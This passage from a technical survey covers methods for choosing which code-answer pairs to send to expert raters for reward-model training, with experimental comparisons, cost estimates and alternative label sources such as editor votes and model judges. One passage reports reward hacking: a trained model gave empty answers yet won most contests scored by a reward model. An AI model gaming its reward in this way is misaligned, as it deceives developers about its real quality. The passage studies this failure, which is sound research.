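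The disagreement rule also picks the library pair, but it can rank other pairs differently from information gain. If half the members predict 0.3 and half predict 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the gain is 0.12 bits. If half predict 0.59 and half predict 0.99, the standard deviation is still 0.2, but the gain is 0.21 bits, because a label for B would count heavily against the members that predicted 0.99. Measuring disagreement in scores can be more misleading. Predicted score differences of 5 and 8 are three points apart, yet both give A a more than 99% chance of being chosen. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) estimates both disagreement and information gain from an ensemble, so a developer who has one can try both rules with little extra computation.

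The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. If no labelled pair has involved nested lists, every member may score the shorter of the two functions that remove duplicates higher, and the rule will skip a pair whose label would have exposed the mistake. Cercola and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced RLHF found that selecting by disagreement made results worse on some tasks.

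*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a different objection, that information gain measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, even though some parameters hardly affect the predictions the developer needs. For example, a pair in a rarely used programming language might have a high gain but improve predictions only for that language. Choosing pairs only from requests like those of actual users reduces this problem.

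### Optimal design and varied batches

The formulas above score each pair separately, so they can fill a batch with pairs that all teach the same thing. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, scores the batch as a whole. For a linear reward model, Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information from one pair as

information = p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ lists the differences between the two answers' features, and Δφ Δφᵀ is the matrix of all products of those differences. The D-optimal criterion selects the batch for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant or, equivalently, the largest log-determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller range of parameter values is consistent with the labels.

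The table shows three near-ties and two features. The last column gives the sum of the diagonal of each pair's matrix, which measures how informative the pair is on its own.

| Pair | Difference in comments | Difference in error handling | Information alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the budget covers two pairs, ranking pairs individually selects X and Y. Labels on both would provide a lot of information about comments but almost none about error handling, so the determinant of their combined matrix is only 0.0025. The determinant for X and Z is 0.25, a hundred times larger, so the D-optimal criterion selects X and Z.

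Zhao and Jun use a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features to show the harm of ignoring variety. Sixty pairs were easy and differed in many ways, while the other 40 were near-ties that, apart from their small score differences, varied along a single direction. A rule that always selected the pair closest to a tie used most of its labels on the near-ties. The labels it collected gave so little information about the other directions that many of the easy pairs remained uncertain, and it did much worse than every other rule tested, including random choice.

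A developer can build a varied batch by adding one pair at a time and recalculating the determinant each time. Two cruder methods are to limit the number of pairs per request, or to group similar pairs and take the best from each group. All these methods rely on features that describe the programs well. Liu and colleagues warn that optimal design often treats a neural reward model as approximately linear near its current parameters, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is.

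### Rules from dueling bandits

In the dueling-bandit problem, a system repeatedly shows a user two options and learns only which one the user prefers. The system tries to find the best option while showing poor ones as rarely as possible. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) proposes a rule that selects both options using random draws based on the preferences observed so far.

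For every two programs, the rule keeps a probability distribution for the chance that one beats the other. If A has beaten B in three of four comparisons, this is a Beta(4, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.67. The rule then selects a pair in two steps:

1. Draw one win probability for every two programs. The first choice is the program that beats the most others in this draw, after excluding programs that are unlikely to be the overall winner.
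2. Draw new win probabilities for the other programs against the first choice. The second choice is the program with the highest draw, after excluding any that almost certainly beats the first choice.

Random draws give programs with few comparisons a chance to be chosen. If A has won three of four comparisons with B, about 19% of draws still favour B. If A has won 30 of 40, fewer than one in a thousand do, so the rule gradually stops exploring comparisons whose outcome is clear.

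In the second step, the first choice also competes against itself, with a win probability of 0.5. If every rival's draw is lower, the rule compares the program with itself. This is sensible for a search engine meant to show its best result, but a rater would learn nothing from two copies of the same program. A developer collecting labels therefore has to require two different programs.

Melikidze and colleagues use a version that makes two independent draws of all the answers' scores and selects the highest-scoring answer in each. They also test a rule called InfoMax, which selects the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, regardless of quality. Cercola and colleagues consider both quality and uncertainty. They draw scores to choose the first answer, then choose the second by a weighted sum of how good it seems and how uncertain the comparison is. In a test on a mathematical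 function with two variables, their method found the optimum with the fewest comparisons when the two weights were equal.

Bandit rules concentrate on the best answers, which is useful for finding a good program for each request, but a reward model also has to rank the mediocre ones. Zhao and Jun give the example of a model that correctly identifies the best of three answers but can't order the other two. It would look perfect if judged only by its top choice, but training also depends on the scores of weaker answers.

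### The case for near-ties

The factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information is 0.25 for a near-tie and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. If the features differ by the same amount, a near-tie therefore contains about five times as much information. This seems to conflict with the example of the comments pair, which had four predictions of 0.5 and no information gain. The two results agree once the model's remaining uncertainty is taken into account. When that uncertainty is small, the gain in bits is approximately

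0.72 × p(1 − p) × variance of the predicted score difference

All the members predicted the same score difference for the comments pair, so the variance was zero. A near-tie is worth labelling only while the score difference is uncertain.

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, and they select near-ties because those are the hardest to get right. They calculate a confidence interval for each score difference. Once the interval excludes zero, the winner is known with high confidence, and further labels on that pair are unnecessary even if the interval is wide. Their simpler rule selects the pair with the largest value of

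half the width of the interval − size of the estimated score difference

A pair with an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 has a value of −0.5, and its winner is settled. Another pair, at 0.2 ± 0.5, has a value of 0.3, so the rule selects it. G-optimal design would select the first pair because it uses only the width of the intervals.

Zhao and Jun prove that, in a simple case, their rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose there are 100 pairs and a label on one gives no information about the others. Ninety-nine pairs have a score difference of 1, and the last has a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the width rule needs about 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels because it keeps selecting all the pairs. Their rule needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200. Real pairs share features, so a label on one usually helps with others and the reduction would be smaller.

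They also tested the rule on the conversations in HH-RLHF, training only a linear layer on top of a small language model. The rule produced a more accurate reward model than either D-optimal design or selecting the pairs closest to a tie. D-optimal design started well but then stalled, while selecting near-ties started slowly and caught up later.

One objection to this approach is that it treats every wrongly ranked pair as equally harmful. If two programs differ by 0.05 points, training against a reward model that misranks them does little harm. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they do not know how improvements in the reward model affect the language model trained with it.

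### Optimising the trained model instead

Han and colleagues choose pairs for their effect on the final model. They measure its quality by the training objective from the first section, which is the average true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With enough labels and under several assumptions, they prove that a model trained by DPO falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

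trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of labels. The matrix Σ records how much the selected pairs differ in each direction, and I records how strongly each direction affects the model's probabilities. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from the same pairs can do better by more than a constant factor. Halving the trace therefore improves the bound as much as doubling the number of labels.

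Suppose the pairs can differ in error handling, which has a weight of 9 in I, or in comments, which have a weight of 1. If a share w of the labels goes to pairs that differ in error handling, the trace is proportional to

9 / w + 1 / (1 − w)

An even split gives 20, and the best choice, w = 0.75, gives 16, so the developer needs 20% fewer labels for the same bound. A quarter of the labels still go to comments, because without any the model would learn nothing about that direction.

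The criterion favours pairs whose answers differ in ways relevant to the model. It does not favour near-ties, because it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which the proof absorbs into its constants. Han and colleagues note that near-duplicate answers provide little information about how the model should change, however many of them raters compare.

However, a near-tie doesn't have to be a near-duplicate. This matters because the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features, as shown in the last column of the next table.

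| Pair | p | Squared feature difference | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function with a variable renamed | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The two functions that remove duplicates | 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| A working program and one that does not compile | 0.95 | 4 | 0.19 |

Zhao and Jun's rule would also tend to avoid the pair with the renamed variable, because nearly identical features give a narrow confidence interval. It therefore agrees with Han and colleagues' criterion on near-duplicates. The two differ mainly on whether a close contest is a reason to select a pair.

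The two methods also suit different stages of a project. Han and colleagues' criterion needs no labels, so a developer can use it to choose a first batch before any rater starts work. Zhao and Jun's rule needs some labels first, to estimate which pairs are close. Han and colleagues' criterion uses the starting model in place of the unknown best one, and its guarantee weakens as the difference between the two grows, although in simulations the substitution made almost no difference to the results.

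Some methods look for pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. Melikidze and colleagues propose two such rules, based on the hypothesis that training depends more on the gap in quality between two answers than on how good either one is. One rule makes random draws of the answers' scores and pairs the highest-scoring answer in one draw with the lowest-scoring answer in another. The other selects the pair with the largest plausible gap. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that selects by the model's uncertainty and then filters by the difference in reward. The next section compares such rules with random choice.

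### Why near-ties in code may be expensive

Zhao and Jun count labels, not the minutes raters spend on them. For code, that time probably rises as the two programs get closer in quality. A rater who sees one program crash on an ordinary input can stop there. If both programs work, the rater has to look for rarer faults, compare the programs' speed and decide whether one program's advantages outweigh the other's.

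The 2024 timing study is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the efficiency and security pairs that took raters longest differed from the correctness pairs in subject as well as difficulty. Some near-ties may even be quick to label, since a rater who sees two clean, working programs may choose one without much thought. That would save time but make the labels less reliable.

Label errors can cancel out the advantage of near-ties. With perfect raters, the information from a label is 0.25 for a near-tie and 0.09 for a pair on which p is 0.9. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong on the near-tie, which is the individual error rate that the timing study implied for efficiency, and 5% are wrong on the clearer pair. By the earlier formula for label errors, the information falls to 0.04 for the near-tie and 0.054 for the clearer pair, so a label on the clearer pair is now more informative.

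Some pairs of code responses are nearly tied only because the request leaves out context, such as the length of the lists in the example of removing duplicates. Adding that context, as an earlier section suggested, may make one response clearly better and the label useful.

### Gain per minute of rater time

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of rater hours and wants the largest total information gain. If a selected pair yields less gain per minute than one left out, moving time from the first to the second increases the total. The developer should therefore select pairs in decreasing order of

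expected gain / expected rater time

until the hours run out. This assumes that the gains add up and that each pair takes a small share of the time available.

The ratio can reverse the order of two pairs. In this invented example, ranking by gain per label alone would put the near-tie first.

| | Near-tie between two patches | Clearer pair of short functions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.30 bits | 0.15 bits |
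| Expected rater time | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Gain per minute | 0.015 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Gain from an hour on similar pairs | 0.90 bits | 1.50 bits |

The expected gain should also allow for labels that are wrong or unusable. If a random quarter of labels are flipped, the ensemble's predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for the library pair become 0.7 and 0.3, and the gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.12. If raters will probably call half of such pairs equal and the developer discards ties, the gain halves to 0.06 bits.

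To estimate rater time, the developer can record how long each label takes and fit a simple model that predicts this time from the programs' length, the number of files and whether the code is ready to run. The recorded times will include interruptions, so medians are safer than averages. Cercola and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement learning research that included the cost of queries in the objective.

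Pairs from the same problem share some of the labeling work. At the rates assumed earlier for a large project, the first pair takes an hour and a second pair with two new solutions takes only 20 minutes, so the second is an equally good choice if its gain is a third of the first's. This time saving favors choosing several pairs from the same problem, while optimal design aims for variety. Recalculating the gain after each selection balances the time saved against variety, because another pair from the same problem adds less once the model has learned from the first.

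Dividing by time also favours short, self-contained programs, and a reward model trained only on those may be unreliable on large projects. The developer can prevent this by giving each type of work its own share of rater hours and applying the ratio within each type. If half of users' requests concern existing projects, for example, half the rater hours could go to such requests even though each label takes longer.

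### Signals from running and comparing the code

Developers can test and measure programs before a rater sees them, so they can select pairs in ways that aren't possible with ordinary text. Researchers have used several of these methods to build training data, mostly with automatic labels. The other methods in the table are proposals based on the arguments above.

| Signal | How it can guide selection | Status |
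|---|---|---|
| One program passes the tests and the other fails | Take the label from the tests and save raters for other pairs | Tried with automatic labels |
| Speed, complexity or length differs most | Compare the programs at the two extremes | Tried with automatic labels |
| The text differs most | Avoid near-duplicates | Tried with human raters in the 2024 timing study |
| Outputs differ on a generated input | Show raters that input | Proposal for human raters |
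| The reward model prefers a program that fails the tests | Add the pair with the tests' label and look for similar ones | Proposal |
| The structure differs after names and layout are standardised | Detect near-duplicates more reliably | Proposal |

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses tests of individual functions to help choose which programs to pair. It samples eight programs per problem and pairs one that passes the overall test with one that fails. For the passing program, it favors one whose tested functions all pass. For the failing program, it favors one in which some functions pass and others fail, because those results show which part caused the failure.

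*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) measures solutions to the APPS problems and pairs the fastest solution to each problem with the slowest, the most complex with the least complex, and the longest with the shortest. This yields about 3,350 pairs for each quality. Using extremes makes the automatic labels dependable, but these pairs are less useful to give to human raters, who would be paid to confirm a difference that a program has already measured. Raters are more valuable when the measurements conflict, such as when the faster solution is also much more complex.

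Text difference is easy to calculate, but it can overstate or understate how differently two programs behave. Edit distance counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one program into the other. Renaming every variable produces a large distance without changing what the program does, while replacing "<" with "<=" produces a distance of 1 and may introduce a bug. Standardising names and layout before the comparison removes the first problem, but the second requires running the code.

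To find inputs on which two programs behave differently, a developer can generate many inputs, run both programs on each, and compare the results. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) uses pairwise questions to find the correct program among several candidates, but a language model answers them. The method provably finds the correct program if all the answers are accurate, and otherwise its chance of success has a known lower bound. Some of the questions are membership queries, which in the theory it draws on concern the right result for a particular input.

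A human rater could answer such questions too. Of the two functions that remove duplicates, Answer A returns 1 for the input [[1], [1]] and Answer B stops with an error. Showing the rater this difference at the start might save several minutes and prevent a wrong label. But the rater also needs to know whether users would supply such a list. An automatic search will often find inputs that break one program but never occur in practice, and showing them could make raters reject the program that users would prefer.

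If the two programs give the same output on every generated input, the pair may still be worth labelling for readability or speed. The developer can tell raters about the match so that they spend less time looking for bugs. But matching outputs don't prove that the programs are equivalent. In the earlier example of n empty lists, the programs differ only when other code modifies the result, so a generator would have to test that case to tell them apart.

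## Whether selected pairs beat random ones

A selection rule saves money only if a model learns more from the selected pairs than from the same number of random ones. Some experiments showed large gains over random choice, and others showed none. The results depend mainly on where the candidate answers came from and how the researchers measured success.

### Robots, mazes and short video clips

Selection by disagreement goes back to early work on RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips. They selected the pairs by disagreement, which they called a crude approximation, and reported that this made performance worse on some tasks. A wasted label cost them little, because each clip lasted one or two seconds and contractors answered in three to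 five seconds. Even at $100 an hour, a five-second answer would cost about 14 cents.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* includes a small test in which six people judged behaviour in a simulated maze. Each person labelled 100 pairs, and the researchers trained on 15 labels chosen at random or by a rule. With everyone's labels pooled, the trained system scored 122.5 with random choice, 122.6 with ensemble disagreement and 103.6 with the ensemble's information gain. The scores have no error bars, so the lower score for information gain may be due to chance. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear benefit to the small pool of pairs, because disagreement consistently beat random choice on their original dataset, where the rule had far more pairs to choose from.

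Selecting from a larger pool may still bring only a small gain. In *LEMUR* (2026), which also covers simulated control tasks, an entropy rule that selected comparisons from a pool ten times the usual size did only modestly better than random choice. The amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more than the rule's choice of comparisons.

### A few hundred labels for small language models

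*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer gain. The researchers used DPO to train two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of several thousand requests, and the researchers used a rule to choose 128 of these pairs for GPT-4 to label. They then retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels collected so far.

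Their preferred rule selects the pairs with the largest score difference under DPO's reward formula, so it avoids near-ties. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's reviews or to human-written summaries, with standard errors over nine runs.

| Task and number of labels | Random pairs | Largest score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% ± 0.8 | 82% ± 0.5 |
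| Film reviews, 512 | 84% ± 0.4 | 87% ± 0.7 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% ± 0.4 | 90% ± 0.4 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% ± 1.0 | 56% ± 1.2 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% ± 1.2 | 60% ± 0.9 |

On film reviews, linear interpolation suggests that the rule would reach 88% with about 600 labels, roughly a fifth fewer than random choice would need. The first 128 labels gave no advantage. Before any training, DPO's formula gives every answer the same score, so the rule has no basis for ranking. A rule based only on the entropy of the model's answers did about as well as random choice.

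Muldrew and colleagues attribute the gain to the way DPO weights each pair by the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome. If the model prefers one answer by three points, the pair's weight is 0.95 when the label contradicts the model and 0.05 when it agrees. The selection rule therefore finds confident mistakes, and the researchers confirmed that its batches contained many of them.

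This can't be the whole explanation. A near-tie has a weight of 0.5 whichever answer wins, so pairs with a wide gap have a higher average weight only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. The two answers in such a pair may also differ more in content, in which case each label changes the model more.

### Choosing among answers from thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues report the largest gains, using an unusually varied pool of candidate answers. For each of about 60,000 general requests, they collected one answer from each of 30 open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used a rule to choose two of the 30 answers, and a large Qwen model scored both from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average was labelled as preferred.

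The researchers used the resulting pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one test, they used DPO and averaged the model's scores on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, factual knowledge and general answers. In the other, they trained it as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier. The table gives the gains over the untrained model in percentage points. The last column gives the average gap between the judge's scores for the two answers.

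| How the two answers were chosen | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 1.0 |
| Widest range of plausible win probabilities | 1.6 | 29.7 | 0.5 |
| Two highest random draws | 2.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 |
| Highest random draw against lowest | 12.7 | 31.2 | 2.8 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 | 2.6 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 3.3 |
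| A large Qwen model against a small one, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 | 1.6 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points after DPO and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant. The two rules that look for a large gap in quality beat random choice on both measures. The two rules above them in the table come from research on dueling bandits, and both did worse than random choice after DPO. One of them, which picks the two highest draws, found excellent answers, as it was designed to, but paired them with answers almost as good. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a weaker and noisier training signal.

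Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset collected without selection.

### How firm the large-gap result is

Repeated runs support the DPO result but not the reward model result. Across five random seeds, the average gain after DPO was 11.4 points when pairs matched the highest draw with the lowest, and 10.1 points when pairs were chosen for the largest plausible gap, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both gains are still more than twice the gain from choosing pairs at random.

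The gains on RewardBench 2, however, fell to 27.7 ± 2.5 and 28.2 ± 1.1, about the same as the 27.8 from the only reported run with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues had tuned each rule separately for the two measures, so the repeated runs may have used settings better suited to DPO. Even so, the lower figures make the reward-model gains in the table doubtful.

Much of the average gain after DPO comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges general answers. Pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked raised that score by 25.9 points, compared with 7.7 for random pairs. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gains are 8.3 points for selected pairs and 3.6 for random ones, so selection still has a clear advantage.

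The choice of training method made as much difference as the choice of pairs. Melikidze and colleagues also trained with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The advantage of pairing the highest with the lowest, rather than choosing pairs at random, shrank from 8.1 points with DPO to 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, where the standard deviation between training runs was also 1.5. Random pairs with SimPO gained 16.6 points, more than any rule achieved with DPO. But that gain required a large dataset, so selection may still save labels. With IPO, the rule that picks the widest range of win probabilities reduced the model's mathematics score from 76% to almost zero.

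The bottom row of the main table gives the results of assuming, without any labels, that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model always writes a better answer than its 0.6-billion-parameter relative. This produced the highest gain after DPO. If the winner of a large-gap pair is that predictable, a developer has little reason to pay an expert to confirm it. However, the same pairs produced by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the pairs' lack of variety.

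### Choosing among one model's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested selection on answers that all came from the model being trained, which DPO updated as the labels arrived. The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels.

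The rule, which Muldrew and colleagues had also tried, combines the entropy of the model's answers with the largest score difference. For five of the 27 comparisons, the table shows the trained model's win rate against its starting point and the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task and model | Source of labels | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
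| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork reward model | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver reward model | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with labels from GPT-5 models. With only three runs each, many of the differences could easily be due to chance. But if the selection rule saved a substantial share of labels, it should have had the higher average in most of the comparisons.

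Some models learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model and lost general ability. In one example, Gemma-2B gave empty answers to all 16 sampled requests after training, yet won more than 70% of its contests by the reward model's scoring. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With the Beaver reward model, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while training on selected pairs left it almost unchanged. The selection rule seems to have prevented occasional failures there, but not reliably, since Llama-3.2-3B collapsed similarly with selected pairs on general instructions.

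### Why the results differ

*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that modern models learn most of what they need in pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts their style and almost any pairs are good enough. This explanation fits the gains that Muldrew and colleagues found with older, smaller models, but not the results of Melikidze and colleagues, whose eight-billion-parameter model was as large as any in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and gained far more from selection.

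The candidate pool is a better explanation. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their highest-against-lowest rule with different groups of models writing the answers:

| Models in the pool | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| The 15 largest | 1.7 |
| The 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | 9.0 |

When only large models wrote answers, the rule produced a smaller gain than random choice had from the full pool (4.6). The rule looks for pairs with a large gap in quality, so it needs poor answers as well as good ones. Answers sampled from a single model on the same request are usually more similar in quality, which leaves fewer such pairs to select.

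Whether a selection rule beats random choice also depends on how success is measured. In the main table, the rule that picks the widest range of win probabilities was slightly better than random choice for training a reward model but clearly worse after DPO. Zhao and Jun, whose rule favours near-ties, also report better results when the reward model picks the best of several answers. Neither reward-model result shows that a model trained against that reward model would improve. Experiments that used DPO are more relevant to a developer who plans to use it.

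Researchers also use the same name for different rules. *CoAct* compares its method with the certainty rule from Muldrew and colleagues, but describes that rule as choosing the pairs on which the model is least certain. The original rule chooses the pairs on which the model is most certain. The comparison in *CoAct* is therefore with a rule that favors near-ties.

Some rules also favor variety, as optimal design does. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) extends an uncertainty rule with a term that rewards variety among the requests. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested no rule of this kind, so its negative result does not cover every method in the previous section.

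### What is missing for code

None of these experiments had programmers compare pieces of code. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to watch video clips, and the maze test had six users. In the three main experiments on text, language models or reward models labelled the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues used no coding benchmark, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* lists code generation as still needing testing. A controlled test with expert raters of code may exist, but without one, any figure for the share of expert labels that selection saves is a guess.

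The savings from large-gap rules are especially unlikely to carry over in full to code. A developer usually runs tests first and sends raters only the programs that pass. These programs resemble the answers from the pool of 15 large models, where most answers are good and the rule gained little. Experts then mainly judge small differences in readability or design, and there is only weak evidence that selecting such pairs improves the final model.

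A model judge also takes no longer to label a close pair than a clear one, but a programmer probably does. All the experiments compared equal numbers of labels, so none of them would show whether a rule that saves labels takes more rater time.

### When selection pays for itself

Selection pays when

labels saved × cost per label > computing cost + cost of delay

*Random Is Hard to Beat* gives a high estimate of the computing cost. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 180.9 seconds with the rule and 9.0 with random choice, about 20 times as long. At $3 per processor hour, the extra 172 seconds would add 14 cents per label if each cycle covered only one label, and far less if it covered a whole batch. Melikidze and colleagues used about 630 processor hours to generate all the answers and select pairs for 60,000 requests, or roughly 3 cents per label at the same price.

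Suppose that random choice needs 1,000 labels and selection achieves the same result with 900. At 14 cents each, selecting the 900 pairs costs about $129. The table shows whether selection is worthwhile at the lowest and highest prices that *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives for its general labels, and at the $39 calculated earlier for three expert raters judging a short exercise.

| Cost per label | Saved on 100 labels | Result after computing costs | Share of labels the rule must save to break even |
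|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10 | Loss of $119 | 59% |
| $0.70 | $70 | Loss of $59 | 17% |
| $39 | $3,900 | Gain of $3,771 | 0.4% |

The 20-fold overhead is thus a strong argument against selection when labels cost a few cents, but it is almost irrelevant when experts supply them. Delay and staff time then matter much more. If the developer refits the model after every 50 labels and three raters, each paid $100 an hour, wait 30 minutes each time, 18 refits cost $2,700, leaving a gain of about $1,070. If an engineer at the same rate also spends 40 hours building and checking the system, that gain becomes a loss of about $2,930.

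The engineer's work costs the same for a larger project, but the saving grows with the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, a 10% reduction saves $39,000, which easily covers the engineering cost. Raters can also keep working during refits by labeling the random pairs that the developer needs for a test set.

Harder pairs could reduce the saving more. If the 900 selected pairs take raters 11% longer on average than random ones, rating them costs almost as much as rating 1,000 random pairs, and any other cost of selection is a net loss. The developer should record rating times and compare the two methods at equal cost.

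A developer can test a selection rule on its own data before relying on it. After raters label 1,000 random pairs, the developer can hide the labels, let the rule choose 300 pairs, and train one model on those and another on 300 chosen at random. Repeating this with several random seeds requires more computing but no more training labels. The test will probably understate the rule's benefit, because 1,000 pairs is a small pool to choose from. But it uses the developer's own raters and code, and the recorded labelling times show whether the chosen pairs took longer to judge.

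## User votes, model judges and synthetic pairs in place of experts

A selection rule reduces the number of labels a developer needs, but an expert still has to supply each one. Developers can get cheaper labels from users, who vote while they use a coding tool, or from a model judge (a language model that chooses the better program), which can label a pair for a cent or less. They can also build synthetic pairs, in which one program should be better by construction. Labels from each source measure something slightly different from an expert's judgment, and collecting more of them doesn't remove that difference.

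### Votes inside a code editor

Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor VS Code, shows a programmer two completions from different models for the same place in a file and records which one the programmer inserts. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used about 500 of these votes to test model judges. The voter is working on the file and knows what the code is for, which a hired rater would have to guess. The two completions typically differ by only about five lines.

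Mittal and colleagues were concerned that some programmers accept the first completion without looking at the second, so they kept only the votes for the second. Suppose 40 of 100 programmers always accept the first completion, and the other 60 compare both and split evenly. The first completion then gets 70 votes, of which 40 (57%) involved no comparison. The second gets 30 votes, all from programmers who compared the two. The filter discards 70% of the votes here, but a company with a popular product can still collect enough.

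Most editors show one suggestion at a time, so they record acceptances and rejections instead of choices between two programs. Cursor turns these responses into rewards, as the first section described, but they are harder to interpret than votes. According to earlier research that Mittal and colleagues cite, developers accept about 25% of GitHub's suggested completions, and a rejection may mean that the suggestion was wrong, that it came too late or that the programmer kept typing. Acceptance also depends on the request. If programmers accept nearly every closing bracket but few complete functions, pairing accepted suggestions with rejected ones from other requests will mostly teach the reward model which requests are easy.

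### Votes after running the code

BigCodeArena (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets voters run both programs before they choose. A voter types a request, and two anonymous models answer it. The site installs the libraries the programs need and runs each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't affect other systems. Both results appear at the same moment, so a fast model has no advantage. The voter can then click through a generated website, play a game or edit the code before voting for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

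In five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models from early 2025. Zhuo and colleagues dropped those with fewer than two rounds or no executed code, which left 4,731 votes. At that rate, a set as large as the code part of HelpSteer3-Preference would take more than nine months, so free votes can be slow to collect without a large audience.

Little is known about most of the voters. They came from more than 500 internet addresses and received free access to the models instead of pay. Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise. Twelve had at least three years' experience with Python, but only four reported a year or more of JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of web pages, even though web design accounted for 36% of the requests.

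Most users tried the programs only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which someone operated a program's interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Developers in the 2024 timing study spent almost eight minutes on a pair, although that included reading the code.

The votes were nevertheless close to expert opinion. Two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, judged 470 of the pairs without seeing the original votes. They had to run every program and had up to ten minutes per comparison. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%. An expert therefore agreed with a voter about as often as with the other expert. Agreement is probably high because in many of these comparisons one program obviously fails, for example by producing a blank page or a broken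 game. Zhuo and colleagues also report kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 between the votes and the experts. Both values imply a chance agreement of 50%, as if there were only two possible labels, so it is unclear how they counted ties.

The experts ran the same programs and saw the same screens, so their agreement is little evidence about qualities that don't appear on a screen. In one recorded conversation, a user asked for an event planner, entered a test event to see whether the form worked, and then called the interface "very boring looking" and requested emojis and brighter colours. A vote from that conversation is good evidence about function and appearance, but poor evidence about whether another programmer could maintain the code, which the user may never have read.

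Zhuo and colleagues argue that people can't judge long programs reliably without running them. They measured this effect in model judges, which predicted whether a voter chose the first answer, the second or neither. Adding logs and screenshots of the running programs raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.6% to 63.8% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, from 58.7% to 66.2%. On requests to draw diagrams, the Qwen model improved from 56.4% to 76.5%. But InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. A developer could measure the effect on human voters by hiding the running programs from a random half of them and comparing both groups' votes with those of experts.

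### How often a model judge agrees with the user

Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges with a method they call TRACE. Seven were general language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were language models trained specifically to judge, and two were reward models. The judges had to predict real users' choices in three kinds of work:

- completions from Copilot Arena;
- edits from EDIT-Bench, where a user highlights some code and describes a change;
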